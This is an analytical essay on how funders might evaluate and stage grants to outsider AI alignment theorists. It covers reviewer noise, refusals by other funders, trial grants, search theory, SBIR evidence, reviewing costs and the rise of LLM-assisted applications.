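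When reviewers write dollar estimates of what outsiders' theories are worth, their errors probably have a heavier tail than the values they are trying to predict, though this isn't obvious. Payoffs from innovation are heavy-tailed, which favours trusting high scores, but much of that tail comes from luck after the grant, such as whether an AI company happens to need the result. No reviewer could foresee that luck, so the value that even a perfect reviewer could predict must vary less than the payoffs do. Errors can be huge when a reviewer multiplies several guesses, because a hundredfold mistake about the value of a success makes the whole estimate wrong by the same factor.

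A bounded scale, like the LTFF's −5 to +5, limits the influence of one extreme estimate, as does taking the median. If five reviewers value a proposal at $50,000, $50,000, $80,000, $100,000 and $10 million, the mean is about $2.1 million and the median is $80,000. But the fifth reviewer may be the only one who understood the theory, and hits-based giving is partly meant to let that person's judgment prevail. It seems better to have someone else check the step that produced the $10 million estimate than to average it in or discard it.

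### Proposals that others have refused

Learning whether another funder approved or refused a proposal can change a reviewer's estimate of it more than rereading it usually would. A proposal that has passed the 80%-and-5% screen has a 3.1% chance of being promising. That chance drops to 0.7% if another funder with an equally good and fully independent screen has already refused it, and rises to 34% if that funder approved it.

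Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, describes adverse selection as a winner's curse. If others could have funded a project, a grant changes the outcome only where they all declined, and they may have declined because of something they knew. He recommends asking them why, though he admits that they sometimes can't share their reasons or that explaining would take too long. He also warns that many of his points come from reasoning rather than experience.

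The anonymised rejections that Linch published show what a new funder might fail to learn. One academic claimed to have a new line of research on existential safety, in a field that none of the LTFF's managers knew. A respected scientist from a neighbouring field told Linch that the idea was common there. Another applicant wanted to rethink AI safety from an unfamiliar academic perspective, and an acquaintance in the general area found the published work lacking in rigour. A third had taken an earlier research grant and produced nothing, not even negative results or an explanation. Other funders or private donors later funded many of the rejected projects. Some donors told a manager that they had given money because they were confident the LTFF would fund the work and they could do it faster, but the LTFF had already turned it down.

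In one case, Linch noticed a few worrying signs in an applicant's history and began to investigate, then learned that another grantmaker had already funded the applicant, apparently without the same checks. When he followed up later, he was reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true. We can't work out an error rate from this, because he chose his examples to illustrate risks and altered or merged some of them. But it does show that a refusal or a rumour is weaker evidence than a funder who hears about it second-hand may think.

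Alexander encountered adverse selection when his biology committee approved of a project's science but a friend who invested in start-ups was wary of the team's situation. The team had once been funded by an incubator known for funding its companies well, and the friend wondered why they were now asking a blogger for money. The friend also noticed that an impressive executive no longer appeared in the more recent reports. A reviewer who read only the proposal would have had no reason to raise either point.

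### The case for funders who don't confer

Linch also gives the main argument on the other side, which is that funders who coordinate closely are more likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose any one funder has a 30% chance of appreciating an excellent but strange theory. If four funders all follow the first one's verdict, the theory has a 30% chance of being funded. If they judge independently, it has a 76% chance. But independence also raises the chance that a bad theory is funded, from 5% to 19% if each funder has a 5% chance of saying yes. The good theory becomes 2.5 times as likely to be funded, and the bad one 3.7 times. That is worth it when successes are very valuable and failures waste little more than the grant money, but it is a poor trade when a bad project can do serious harm.

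*some fun lessons i learned as a junior regrantor* describes a regrantor's independently chosen grants on Manifund as ones that other funders might have missed. Open Philanthropy had more or less passed on two of the projects. The regrantor also held back from funding some exciting projects because other people could evaluate them more easily.

Funders can ask each other for facts without asking for verdicts. In the comments on his essay, Linch wrote that a funder should tell others what it learned about an applicant's honesty, or what an outside expert said about whether the work was new. He thought it should not share the mere fact that a proposal fell below its own threshold, or its opinion of public work that the next funder can read for itself. One commenter, Yellow, objected that private channels let one acquaintance's judgment affect an applicant's later applications, and wanted funders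 either to state their concerns in public or to drop them. For small grants, the effort of checking is another drawback. Austin Chen said that Manifund had checked with other funders on about two of its first 20 grants.

### Judging someone with no record

Reviewers rely on a few signs to judge outsiders. A sign is useful to the extent that promising applicants show it more often than others do. If 90% of promising applicants write clearly and 45% of the rest do, clear writing only doubles the odds that an applicant is promising, for example from one in 500 to one in 250.

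*Clear writing* is mostly useful for ruling applicants out. Alexander found that most applicants wrote terribly, often spending nearly all their space on why a problem was bad and only two or three sentences on what they would do. An alignment application like that would be full of warnings about AI, with almost nothing about the theory. But one of his worst examples came from a team of PhDs who had already won millions from a government agency. Language models can also now tidy up anyone's prose, so good writing is probably weaker evidence than it was in 2019.

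*Engagement with prior work* is harder to fake and easy for a specialist to check, as the case of the academic with the supposedly new line of research shows. The reviewer should expect applicants to know the field, not to agree with it. An applicant who thinks the established groups have made a basic mistake should be able to describe those groups' position in terms the groups would accept.

*Response to criticism* looks like the most informative of these signs, though nobody has tested it. A reviewer can point out a gap in an argument and see within days whether the applicant repairs it, concedes it, or repeats the argument at greater length. Habryka gave Turner credit for asking for feedback early and in public. This check works best on definite errors, because an applicant who refuses to abandon an unfashionable direction may be either stubborn or right.

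*Endorsement by a trusted researcher* is stronger evidence the more willing that researcher is to say no. Alexander was astonished when a project arrived with the backing of George Church, a famous Harvard geneticist, but less astonished when two more did. One of his evaluators, who worked for Church, explained that Church had many students and was bad at refusing people. So a funder should ask how many others the endorser has recommended lately, whether the endorser has read the theory or just likes the person, and where the endorser got the opinion. Alexander warns of cascades in which each funder counts the previous ones as evidence, so that an applicant can end up with three backers when only one has examined the project.

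David Girardo's 2019 grant shows how hard it is to find independent reviewers in a small field. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a MIRI researcher, recommended him for funding, and MIRI researchers were then to judge his work. This arrangement might have been fair, but it relied on MIRI for both the recommendation and the evaluation.

Alex Zhu's recommendation of Anand Srinivasan raises a different problem, because the two had founded a company together. Zhu had seen Srinivasan run a team of six engineers for two years, so he knew more about him than a stranger could learn from an application form. That experience is good evidence about whether someone is honest and finishes things, but much weaker evidence about whether a theory of what AI systems can represent is correct. Friendship could easily have biased Zhu's view of the theory. His published reasons are nearly word for word the ones he gave for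 Nikhil Kunapuli, so a reader can't tell how working with Srinivasan affected his assessment.

When Alexander found an application from somebody he had been dating, he took the strict approach and told the applicant he couldn't evaluate it. A fund with a handful of managers and few qualified readers would lose a lot of knowledge if it always did that. It could let a manager who is friends with an applicant describe what they have seen, leave the scoring to the other managers, and send the theory to a reader who knows neither of them. It should also publish what that reader concludes when the grant ends.

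## How large should the first grant be, and when should a second follow?

Before making a grant, a funder can read what an outsider has already written and ask others about the person. Afterwards, it can also see what the outsider did with several weeks or months of paid time. A first grant therefore partly buys information, which is worth paying for only if it might change the funder's next decision.

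### Funding a hundred candidates in one step or two

Suppose a funder has 100 candidates, one of whom is good, meaning they would produce a hit if properly supported. Giving each of them $55,000 costs $5.5 million and is certain to fund the good one. The funder could instead give everyone $5,000, check what they produce, and give another $50,000 only to those who pass. If the check passes 80% of good theorists and 10% of bad ones, an average of 10.7 people get the second grant. If it passes 10% of both groups, an average of ten people get it, more or less at random.

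| Plan | Total cost | Good theorists funded, on average | Cost per good theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| $55,000 to everyone | $5.5 million | 1 | $5.5 million |
| $5,000 each, then an informative check | $1.035 million | 0.8 | $1.3 million |
| $5,000 each, then an uninformative check | $1.0 million | 0.1 | $10 million |

So staging cuts the cost per good theorist by about three-quarters if the check works, and nearly doubles it if the check is worthless.

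If a good theorist brings the funder the $5 million of benefit assumed earlier, funding everyone loses $500,000. With the informative check, the second round produces $4 million of expected benefit for $535,000. Spread over 100 candidates, the net gain is $34,650 each, which is the most the funder should pay for each first look. The other costs of a $5,000 grant were $15,700 in the earlier example, which would leave about $19,000 for the grant itself.

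The check before the second grant doesn't have to be very good. If it passes 10% of bad theorists, staging breaks even, counting only grant money, when it passes about 20% of good ones. A larger first grant can also pay for itself by making the check more accurate. Tripling the first grant from $5,000 to $15,000 keeps the cost per good theorist at about $2.5 million if the extra time raises the share of good theorists who pass from 40% to 80%. The larger grant is then the better choice because it finds twice as many good theorists among the same candidates.

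Staging becomes less attractive as the benefit from each good theorist rises, because the check misses one good theorist in five. If that benefit is above about $22 million, the funder does better to give all 100 people the full $55,000. Anyone who thinks a single theory could be worth hundreds of millions therefore has reason to be wary of small trial grants.

### What a few months can reveal

Alex Turner's work on impact measures shows what a funder could look for. In the application EA Funds published, he was looking for an equation that would make an agent stop after a few thousand paperclips, even when told to produce as many as possible. A few months is long enough to write down such an equation and work through a toy case, like a robot in a small grid of rooms. It may also be long enough to prove that the equation has a desired property, or to answer a known objection, such as that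 an agent might undo its own useful work to keep the measured change small.

A definition by itself is weak evidence, because almost anyone can produce one. A toy case is better evidence if the theorist predicted the result. A proof shows that the theorist can do mathematics, but the theorem may not matter. An abandoned claim can be as informative as any of these, because someone who finds and clearly explains the flaw in their own idea is probably worth reading again.

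None of this shows that a theory will help anyone build a safe AI system. In a few months the funder learns more about the person than about the theory. That knowledge is still useful if most of the value comes from finding unusually good researchers. But if the same reviewers judge the new work by the same impressions that got the applicant funded, the check will add little information, and the result will be closer to the $10 million case than to the $1.3 million one.

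Refine, a short incubator at the AI safety company Conjecture, tried to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own. Adam Shimi, the theorist whom the LTFF had paid in 2021, ran it. By his count in *What I Learned Running Refine*, none of the five participants in the first cohort met that goal. Two were pursuing their own research bets, though not radically new ones, and one was still working out an agenda. Another had found a neglected opportunity to help the field grow, and the fifth felt they needed to learn more before working on alignment directly.

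A funder can learn almost nothing about how often outsiders succeed from zero successes among five participants, because a programme with a 1% success rate would get that result 95% of the time. The differences between the participants are more informative, and would have given a funder good reason to treat the five differently when deciding on second grants. Shimi also lists traits that such a programme should select for, including generating one's own ideas, updating after mistakes and tolerating the hardships of independent work. A funder can observe all three more easily over several months than in an application.

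Even cheaper trials are possible. AI Safety at UCLA, a student group, ran a weekend workshop where people tested their aptitude for theoretical alignment by working on open problems. A weekend could show whether someone enjoys the work and how they respond when stuck, but it is probably too short to develop a new theory.

### Why an uncertain candidate may come first

A funder with limited time also has to decide whom to investigate first. Weitzman solved a general version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). In his example, a company can research two ways to make a product more cheaply but will use only one of them. "Alpha" costs 15 to research and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. "Omega" costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. After discounting for delay, alpha alone is worth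 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Yet the company should research omega first, because it can skip alpha if omega succeeds and still research alpha if omega fails.

Weitzman imagines the options as closed boxes and gives each a *reservation price*, the sure reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box. If a box costs c to open and has a chance p of containing R, and otherwise contains nothing, its reservation price without discounting is

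z = R − c ÷ p

The searcher opens the box with the highest z first and stops once the best reward found exceeds the z of every unopened box. Outcomes below z don't affect the order, so a candidate who will probably produce nothing can still be the right one to try first.

Suppose it costs $20,000 to investigate either a conventional student with a 50% chance of producing $200,000 of value or an outsider with a 1% chance of producing $10 million. Both have an expected net gain of $80,000, but the student's reservation price is $160,000 and the outsider's is $8 million, so the funder should investigate the outsider first. *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, explains a similar case by what the searcher learns. Here, the funder will still want to investigate the outsider whatever it learns about the student, but if the outsider succeeds, it won't need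 to investigate the student.

Choosing the better order helps very little in this case. The funder saves the $20,000 only if the outsider succeeds, so the expected saving is $200. In Weitzman's example, the better order raises the expected value only from 55.9 to 56.3. Both calculations assume that the searcher keeps only the best reward, whereas a funder can benefit from several theorists at once. If their contributions add up, the order saves nothing, and the funder should investigate everyone for whom the expected gain exceeds the cost.

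Weitzman's rule for candidates who are all seeking the same result is more useful. Under this rule, the funder should start with the candidate who has the highest chance of success per dollar. An outsider with a 1% chance for $5,000 comes before an established researcher with a 3% chance for $30,000, because the outsider offers twice the chance per dollar.

Staged grants also break some of the model's assumptions. In the model, opening a box reveals everything in it, while three months of theory reveals only a little. Weitzman also leaves out searching in parallel, abandoning a project partway through, and learning about one box from another. Leaving out learning seems less serious, since Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, found that reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of learning rules. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora’s box*,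 lets the searcher take a box without inspecting it, as a funder might give somebody $55,000 with no trial. This can change both the order of inspection and when to stop.

### Small first awards to start-ups and laboratories

The best evidence on staged awards comes from American energy companies. Under the US government's Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), the Department of Energy gave phase 1 awards of up to $150,000 for about nine months of proof-of-concept work. Winners who showed progress could apply for phase 2, worth up to $1 million over two years. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) therefore compares companies just above the cutoff with similar companies just below it. Phase 1 roughly doubled a company's chance of getting venture capital. An earlier version, *Financing Constraints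 as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), reports an increase from 10% to 19%.

Phase 2 achieved much less per dollar. In 2012, the department spent $38 million on 257 phase 1 awards and $112 million on 111 phase 2 awards, according to *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy’s Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs* (Howell, 2019). Howell calculates that moving all the phase 2 money to phase 1 would have multiplied the programme's effect on citation-weighted patents by about 2.5. The size of the patent effect depends heavily on the statistical model, and she had too few phase 2 applicants to compare companies on either side of a cutoff. She stops short of recommending the change, partly because the prospect of phase 2 attracts companies to phase 1.

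Of the companies that won phase 1 awards and raised venture capital within two years, 55% did not apply for phase 2. Successful theorists could easily skip a second grant too. Steven Byrnes had a research post about a year after his grant, so a funder that counted only renewals as successes would have missed one of the best outcomes in the field.

Howell also found that the officials' rankings did not predict which companies would do well, once she accounted for who had won. That makes it unlikely that investors treated the award as a mark of quality. More likely, the money paid for prototypes, which investors could then examine. A theorist's nearest equivalent to a prototype is a toy case or a proof, and neither shows an outsider that the theory works. So the study supports spreading small awards widely when experts can't rank applicants, but in alignment theory somebody else is much less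 likely to recognise a success and pay for more work.

In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) compared the grants of 374 Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry and ecology with four measures of impact based on publications and citations. Funding explained at most 28% of the variation in impact between researchers, and impact generally rose less than proportionally with funding. Two researchers with average grants together produced 20% more highly cited papers than one researcher with twice the money. Researchers whose grants increased did not, on average, have more impact afterwards.

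These results are correlations. The Canadian grants also paid for professors' supplies, fieldwork and students, while an exploratory grant often has to pay a lone theorist's rent. Halving the grant may therefore force the theorist to stop working, whereas a professor could continue. Even among the professors, Fortin and Currie saw signs of a threshold at around $16,000 to $25,000 a year, below which more money made no difference, though they had too little data to be sure.

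The case for concentrating money rests partly on track records, which outsiders lack. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* also cites evidence that small groups often have too few people for productive interaction. Lone theorists are about as isolated as researchers can be, so this evidence favours giving them colleagues more than giving them larger stipends.

### When the first grant is too small

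At the LTFF's typical stipend, $5,000 lasts less than three weeks, so anyone who works for several months on a grant of that size needs other income. The fund's invented examples show how much needs vary. In one, a physics PhD student receives $7,500 for four months. In another, a former research manager receives $32,000 for the same period, including an allowance for physical therapy. A small first grant can work well for a student or someone testing one claim in the evenings, but someone who has to leave a job for three months needs about $25,000.

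If the funder offers everyone $5,000 anyway, it selects people with savings. Suppose half of the 100 candidates can't afford to accept and are as likely to be good as the rest. The funder still spends $1.3 million per good theorist, so its spending looks just as effective, but it finds only half as many and never learns about the others.

The founder of Coordinal Research, a start-up that tried to automate AI safety research, suggests in a 2026 postmortem that grants too small for the work "may be net-negative", because they keep people trying without giving them enough to succeed. The founder was spending about $5,000 a month of personal savings during six-month grant cycles, and concluded that the work needed at least 6 to 12 months free from fundraising. Theory needs far less computing and no engineers, so a smaller grant can be enough, but a theorist who spends the last month of a three-month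 grant writing applications loses a third of the research time.

Validation and feedback can matter more to a grantee than the money. Nadia Asparouhova gave nearly $40,000 to 26 people through Helium Grants, a personal programme for projects of almost any kind. In *Advice on starting a microgrant program*, she writes that a number of applicants cared more about the validation than the money, and she advises funders to follow up with grantees instead of just writing cheques. For a theorist with no colleagues, two hours with a good critic may well be worth more than another $1,000, and the funder would learn something from the conversation.

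Short grants also favour quick output. A theorist who knows that reviewers will look in three months has good reason to choose a problem that can be finished by then. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory over many years, and an early check might have found little except unfinished mathematics. A funder can reduce this problem by letting theorists pass the review with a clear account of a failed approach, but some of the problem will remain because a theorist who needs ten years can look the same after three months as one whose approach will never work.

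### Renewing a grant

In the LTFF's 2020 question session, Adam Gleave said that the bar for renewals "does tend to be higher" than for first grants, because the fund was willing to back projects that would probably fail but would not renew one that was clearly not working. He added that a funded period could make people less risky to hire by giving them more work to show.

The calculation supports a higher bar for the second grant. With a benefit of $5 million, a $50,000 second grant breaks even if the theorist has a 1% chance of being good. The funder can stop after a bad result, so a $5,000 first grant followed by the informative check breaks even at about 0.25%, or about 0.65% with the $15,700 of other costs included. A typical candidate has a 1% chance of being good. Passing the check raises that to 7.5%, which easily justifies the second grant, while failing lowers it to 0.2%, which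 doesn't. More than nine in ten of those who pass are still not good, so most second grants will fail as well.

How much a funder learns from a first grant depends on whether anyone reads the results. The Long-Term Future Fund says it required every grantee to report how they had spent the money, but evaluated their past work in detail only when they applied for renewal. Its managers reviewed some other grants informally and considered many too small to evaluate in detail. This saves time, but a theorist who gives up may never explain why, and the funder then can't use that failure to judge the next applicant with a similar idea.

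Small grants sometimes got less checking at the start, too. The smallest grant in the LTFF's April 2019 round was $10,000 for Orpheus Lummis to study AI safety before a doctorate. Oliver Habryka wrote that the size made him more comfortable with "a bit less due diligence", especially since he saw little chance of serious harm. It was probably the grant he felt least confident about among those he recommended in that round. The fund had paid Lummis once before, to run an event that went well. That is reasonable evidence of reliability but weak evidence of research ability, so a funder shouldn't treat a first grant as a completed trial if the second is for a different kind of work.

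Renewal can also become a habit. Among the energy companies, Howell found that an award's effect on patents fell by about 20% with each earlier award the company had won. Seven companies had each submitted more than 50 applications, and officials were already wary of "SBIR mills" that relied on the programme's grants. Repeat winners may simply have needed the money less. For a theorist, the danger is more personal, because a funder that refuses a third grant can end the career that the first two encouraged.

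Deciding in advance what would justify a second grant makes it easier to stop funding. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) sometimes wrote down such criteria informally but had no formal process. Habryka doubted that detailed forecasts were practical for many grants, since a useful set for his own organisation took him at least 5 to 10 hours. A participant in the LTFF session suggested a simpler version, in which managers would predict whether a trusted outsider would rate the grant at least 7 out of 10 a year later. Before paying a theorist's first grant, the funder could name that evaluator and agree on one result that would count as progress and one that would count against the idea.

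## What does reviewing cost, and do such grants attract more weak applications?

Small funders have little time to spare, and even a simple forecast, such as whether an evaluator will rate a grant 7 out of 10, takes some of it. The illustrative calculation priced that time at $300 per application. No alignment funder seems to publish how many hours it spends on each application, but the LTFF's managers have said enough to work out a rough figure.

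### Hours per grant

Reviewing cost the Long-Term Future Fund about $310 per application and $1,030 per grant, or 3% of the average grant. In the 2023 question session with Linch and colleagues, Oliver Habryka estimated that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff, which is 2,700 hours if a full-time year is 1,800 hours. The fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants in the year to March 2023, so it spent about three hours per application, or ten per grant. A job advertisement, *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* (2023), offered $120,000 to $240,000 a year, and the middle of that range is $100 an hour.

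Review times vary widely around the average. The LTFF's managers rejected about a quarter of applications at first sight, judging by its acceptance rates with and without those applications. If those took ten minutes each, the others took about four hours each, on average.

In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), Scott Alexander reports funding 42 of 654 applications, so ACX Grants had to read about 16 for each grant, against 3.3 at the LTFF. At $310 per application, reviewing would cost $4,800 per grant. Alexander probably spent much less. In *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*, he recalls that people told him to reply within a month or two in the first round, which was about as large. One person working full-time for eight weeks would have had less than half an hour per application. At that speed, reviewing would cost about $780 per grant, not counting the experts he borrowed from other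 organisations.

Saving on reviewing can lead to missed ideas and slow replies, and the kind of review that the $1,030 buys works worst for outsiders. Alexander told the rejected applicants of 2025 that he had turned down some great ideas because he couldn't evaluate them in enough depth. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal 2023) reports that the LTFF took a median of 29 days to reply, and a mean of 54. By then a single manager evaluated most applications, and the chair gave them a second look. A former manager commented on the post that people with so little time had relied on their personal networks, which made it easy to fund applicants they already knew of and much less likely that they would notice promising strangers.

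### Why a theory costs more to judge

Some odd ideas take little effort to assess. In 2025 Alexander gave $5,000 to Aaron Silverbook to generate about five thousand novels in which AI behaves well, in the hope that models trained on them would behave better. Alexander had once suggested this as a joke. A reader can see at once what the money buys and roughly what would have to be true for it to help.

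Reviewing an original theory of alignment usually takes a specialist, whose time is worth more than their salary. Bergal wrote that the LTFF struggled to hire managers, especially in technical alignment, because people wanted to concentrate on their own work. She wasn't sure good researchers should take on the extra duty at all. At the time, Open Philanthropy had only one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants.

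Someone in Daniel Eth's tenfold group does research worth about $1 million a year, or $550 an hour. If they need eight hours to understand an unfamiliar theory, each reading costs $4,400. A funder that accepts one application in 20 and sends them all to this reader would spend $88,000 on reviewing per grant, nearly three times the $30,000 grant itself.

A sensible funder would avoid that, for example by having a generalist spend half an hour on each application and pass one in five to the specialist. Reviewing then costs $930 per application and $18,600 per grant. If the extra applications the programme attracts cost the same to review, the illustrative full cost of a $30,000 grant rises from $54,200 to about $69,300, and the break-even probability rises from 1.08% to 1.39%. For a $5,000 grant, the break-even probability rises from 0.41% to 0.72%. Specialist review is therefore a serious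 cost for large exploratory grants and a far heavier burden on the smallest.

Cheaper reviewers would help if their judgment were good enough. Linch argued that a fund needs people who are quite good at the field and can quickly grasp what is going on, even if they aren't its best scientists. Bergal had tried hiring people she considered weaker, but they added to her work because she couldn't tell how far to trust their summaries and felt she had to read the full applications herself. The former manager who commented on her post instead wanted managers with more time and less expertise. Both could be right if the less expert managers only reject hopeless applications, since reviewers agree most about those.

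Confused theories are also slow to refute. Suppose an applicant writes that an AI system's values will survive self-improvement because they are "a topological invariant". The claim takes a minute to write, but to refute it, a mathematician has to ask which space the applicant means, which transformations count as self-improvement, and whether any known invariant has the claimed property. The applicant may then answer that the mathematician took the term too literally. An ordinary funder can reject the proposal as unclear, but a funder looking for neglected theories has less freedom to do so, because a good theory in an unfamiliar vocabulary may look similarly unclear at first.

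### The applicants' hours

Applicants spend time on the process too. *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation* (Adda and Ottaviani, 2023) cites a survey of American astronomers and psychologists in which the lead researcher spent an average of 116 hours on a grant application. If 20 people did that for each award, they would spend a total of 2,320 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

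Applications for exploratory grants are much shorter. If 20 people each fill out a half-hour form like the one at ACX Grants, they spend ten hours in total. But someone who has to turn a pile of notes into a readable theory might easily need 20 hours. If all 20 applicants had to do that, they would spend 400 hours, or ten full-time weeks, applying for a stipend that lasts less than 16 weeks.

The formula for full cost leaves out the time applicants spend on proposals. How much this matters depends on what they would have done instead. A funder loses little if a retired engineer spends a weekend on a form, but more if 20 trained alignment researchers do. Some of the effort is useful, because applicants can find gaps in their arguments while writing a proposal.

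### Unreliable reviewers attract more applicants

People decide whether to apply partly by guessing how reviewers will treat them. In Adda and Ottaviani's model, each candidate knows the merit of their own project, θ. Applying costs them c, and winning is worth v to them. Reviewers see only a noisy signal of merit,

x = θ + σε

where ε is a random error and σ sets its size. The funder gives its fixed budget to the applications with the highest signals. A candidate applies if v times the chance of winning is at least c, so the chance has to be at least c ÷ v. Since better candidates have better chances, everyone above some level of merit applies and everyone below it stays away.

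More noise makes the chance of winning depend less on merit. Strong candidates win less often, which leaves more grants for weaker ones, so some people who would otherwise stay away find it worth applying. The model therefore predicts that the number of applications rises with noise.

To get a rough idea of the size of the effect, suppose there are 1,000 potential applicants and 20 grants, merit and errors follow bell curves, and a 5% chance of winning is enough to make people apply.

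| Reliability of reviewers' scores | Applicants | Applications per grant | Review cost per grant at $310 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 76 | 3.8 | $1,200 |
| 0.5 | 136 | 6.8 | $2,100 |
| 0.2 | 215 | 10.8 | $3,300 |

When reliability falls from 0.5 to 0.2, each grant attracts about four more applications, which is also the number assumed in the illustrative calculation. The additional applicants all have less merit than anyone who applied before.

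Adda and Ottaviani tested the prediction on the European Research Council. In 2014 the council changed its rules so that each panel's budget depended on its share of applications across all of science, rather than just within its own broad domain. They measured the noise in each field's reviews using grades from the Research Council of Norway. After the reform, fields with one standard deviation more noise gained about 0.4 standard deviations in both applications and budget share. Funding rose by 60% for the social sciences and humanities and fell by 20% for the life sciences.

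The effect would probably be weaker at a small alignment fund. At the research council, a field that drew more applications received more money, which encouraged still more people to apply. An alignment fund has a fixed budget, so each new applicant reduces everyone else's chances.

A funder that announces it backs odd theories makes its reviews noisier, or at least leads candidates to expect noisier reviews. It tells them that strange vocabulary or a lack of credentials won't count against them as usual. This encourages neglected geniuses to apply, along with everyone else who uses strange vocabulary.

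### Effort spent on winning

The model assumes that applying takes a fixed amount of effort, but applicants can choose how hard to work on a proposal. Gross and Bergstrom (2019) study that choice in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*. A researcher with an idea of value v can write a stronger proposal by giving up more research time, and a good idea is easier to write up well than a poor one. Winning may also bring a private reward, v₀, such as prestige or promotion, that doesn't benefit science.

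The logic is easiest to see if reviewers judge perfectly. Let v* be the value of the weakest idea that gets funded. To win, an applicant has to write a proposal so strong that nobody with an idea below v* would find it worth matching. With the cost function that Gross and Bergstrom use as their main example, the research lost by each winner is

v* × (v* + v₀) ÷ v

As money gets scarcer, v* rises and so does the waste. In their example poor ideas are common, good ones are rare, and the best possible idea has a value of 1. Their equations then give these averages per grant:

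| Share of ideas funded | Value of research | Research lost to writing | Net gain | Net gain if v₀ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| 5% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.11 | −0.13 |

A stricter funder gets better research, but applicants lose most of the gain in competing for the grants. If winning brings a private reward, the competition can leave science worse off than no competition would.

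Gross and Bergstrom chose these parameters for illustration, and real reviewers are far from perfect. In their model, unreliable reviewing limits the waste, because top researchers stop polishing their applications once it no longer improves their chances much. The results also describe long-established competitions, where applicants have learned what it takes to win, and applicants to a new fund with a half-hour form haven't learned that yet.

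Outsiders may value a grant for more than its money. Nadia Asparouhova's applicants showed that validation can matter more than the funding, and a grant from a respected alignment funder can make a lone theorist feel like part of the field. People may compete hard for that recognition even when their theory has little chance of success.

Together, the two models predict that a funder with unreliable reviewers will get more applications, and that strong applicants will have less reason to put work into theirs. That saves applicants time, but reviewers have to read more poor writing.

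### The good people an open call brings in

Openness also has benefits, and the LTFF's record suggests they can be large. In 2020 the fund ran fixed rounds and funded 34 of 211 applications, or 16%. It later let people apply at any time, and by 2022–23 it was receiving four times as many applications and funding 30% of them. Bergal guessed that the switch had given the fund's impact a pretty big boost, because the fund reached projects that other funders never saw.

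This doesn't prove that the applicants got better. The fund had much more money to give in the later period, which by itself would raise the acceptance rate. Its managers did say in 2023 that applications had improved, but they were raising money at the time.

Most of the new applicants also came through existing networks. In a manager's rough breakdown of about 200 applications, reported by Linch and colleagues, 50–60% came through the effective altruism community and another 10–15% through AI safety training programmes and similar sources. Fewer than 5% of applicants had found the fund through an online search. A call aimed at outsiders would attract different applicants, so the LTFF's favourable ratio of 3.3 to 1 probably wouldn't hold.

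There is still a good reason to make such a call. In an extension of their model, Adda and Ottaviani find that candidates apply less when they are unsure of their own merit. Theorists without colleagues have few ways to find out whether their work is any good, and the careful ones may well conclude that it isn't. An invitation that describes an acceptable first result, such as one toy case worked out in full, could persuade some of them to apply while encouraging other people less.

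### What language models have changed

Language models reduce the work of applying, so people may apply with a lower chance of winning. In the numerical example with a reliability of 0.5, if the lowest chance at which people apply falls from 5% to 1%, the number of applicants rises from 136 to about 294, or nearly 15 per grant. If language models also make weak proposals read like strong ones, reliability falls and the number rises further.

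ACX Grants shows no sign of such a surge. It received 656 applications in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and 654 in 2025. The mix of applications may still have changed. In his 2025 results, Alexander wrote that a few of the 612 rejected applicants were "suffering from LLM psychosis", a loose name for delusions that grow out of long conversations with a chatbot, and urged them to get help. His programme covers subjects as varied as corn and kidney donation, so a fund that asked for theories of AI would probably get a larger share of such applicants.

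These applicants violate the models' assumption that people estimate their own chances sensibly. Someone whose chatbot has praised their theory for weeks will apply whatever the odds. They may also submit pages of equations and a reply to every objection, so a reviewer can't dismiss them as quickly as an applicant who writes badly.

LessWrong faces the same problem with new users. Its moderators check newcomers' first posts, and in 2025 they published a policy under which text pasted from a language model will usually not meet the site's standards. That is a reasonable rule for a forum, because an author with a real idea can rewrite the post in their own words and try again the next day, whereas a grant applicant may have to wait months to reapply.

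The US National Institutes of Health found that some researchers were submitting very large numbers of applications, in one case more than 40 in a single round. In 2025 it limited each lead researcher to six applications a year and said it would not accept applications written substantially by AI. Such a limit can restrain laboratories that produce proposals in bulk, but it would do little for a fund whose weak applications come from hundreds of people who each apply once.

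### Cheaper ways to turn people down

A rule for screening out applications is worthwhile only if it saves more in reviewing costs than it loses in expected benefit. If a grant has a 1% chance of producing a $5 million benefit, its expected benefit is $50,000, so a rule that shuts out one good outsider in ten loses about $5,000 per grant. At the illustrative reviewing cost of $6,000 per grant, the rule would have to eliminate more than 80% of the reviewing to pay for itself. If using specialists raises that cost to $18,600, eliminating a third of the reviewing is enough.

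**Short forms** don't shut out good outsiders, but they save less time than one would expect. Gross and Bergstrom report that Australia's medical research council halved the length of its application in 2014, and researchers then spent more time on it. Two divisions of the US National Science Foundation introduced a short first stage in 2012, but it didn't meaningfully reduce applicants' workload, and they later dropped it. Gross and Bergstrom's explanation is that applicants match their effort to the value of the prize, whatever the form's length. A $30,000 stipend is a smaller prize than a laboratory's main grant, so a short form may save more time here. It also makes applying easier, which will attract more people. The form should at least ask for a link to earlier writing, since reviewers will learn most from that.

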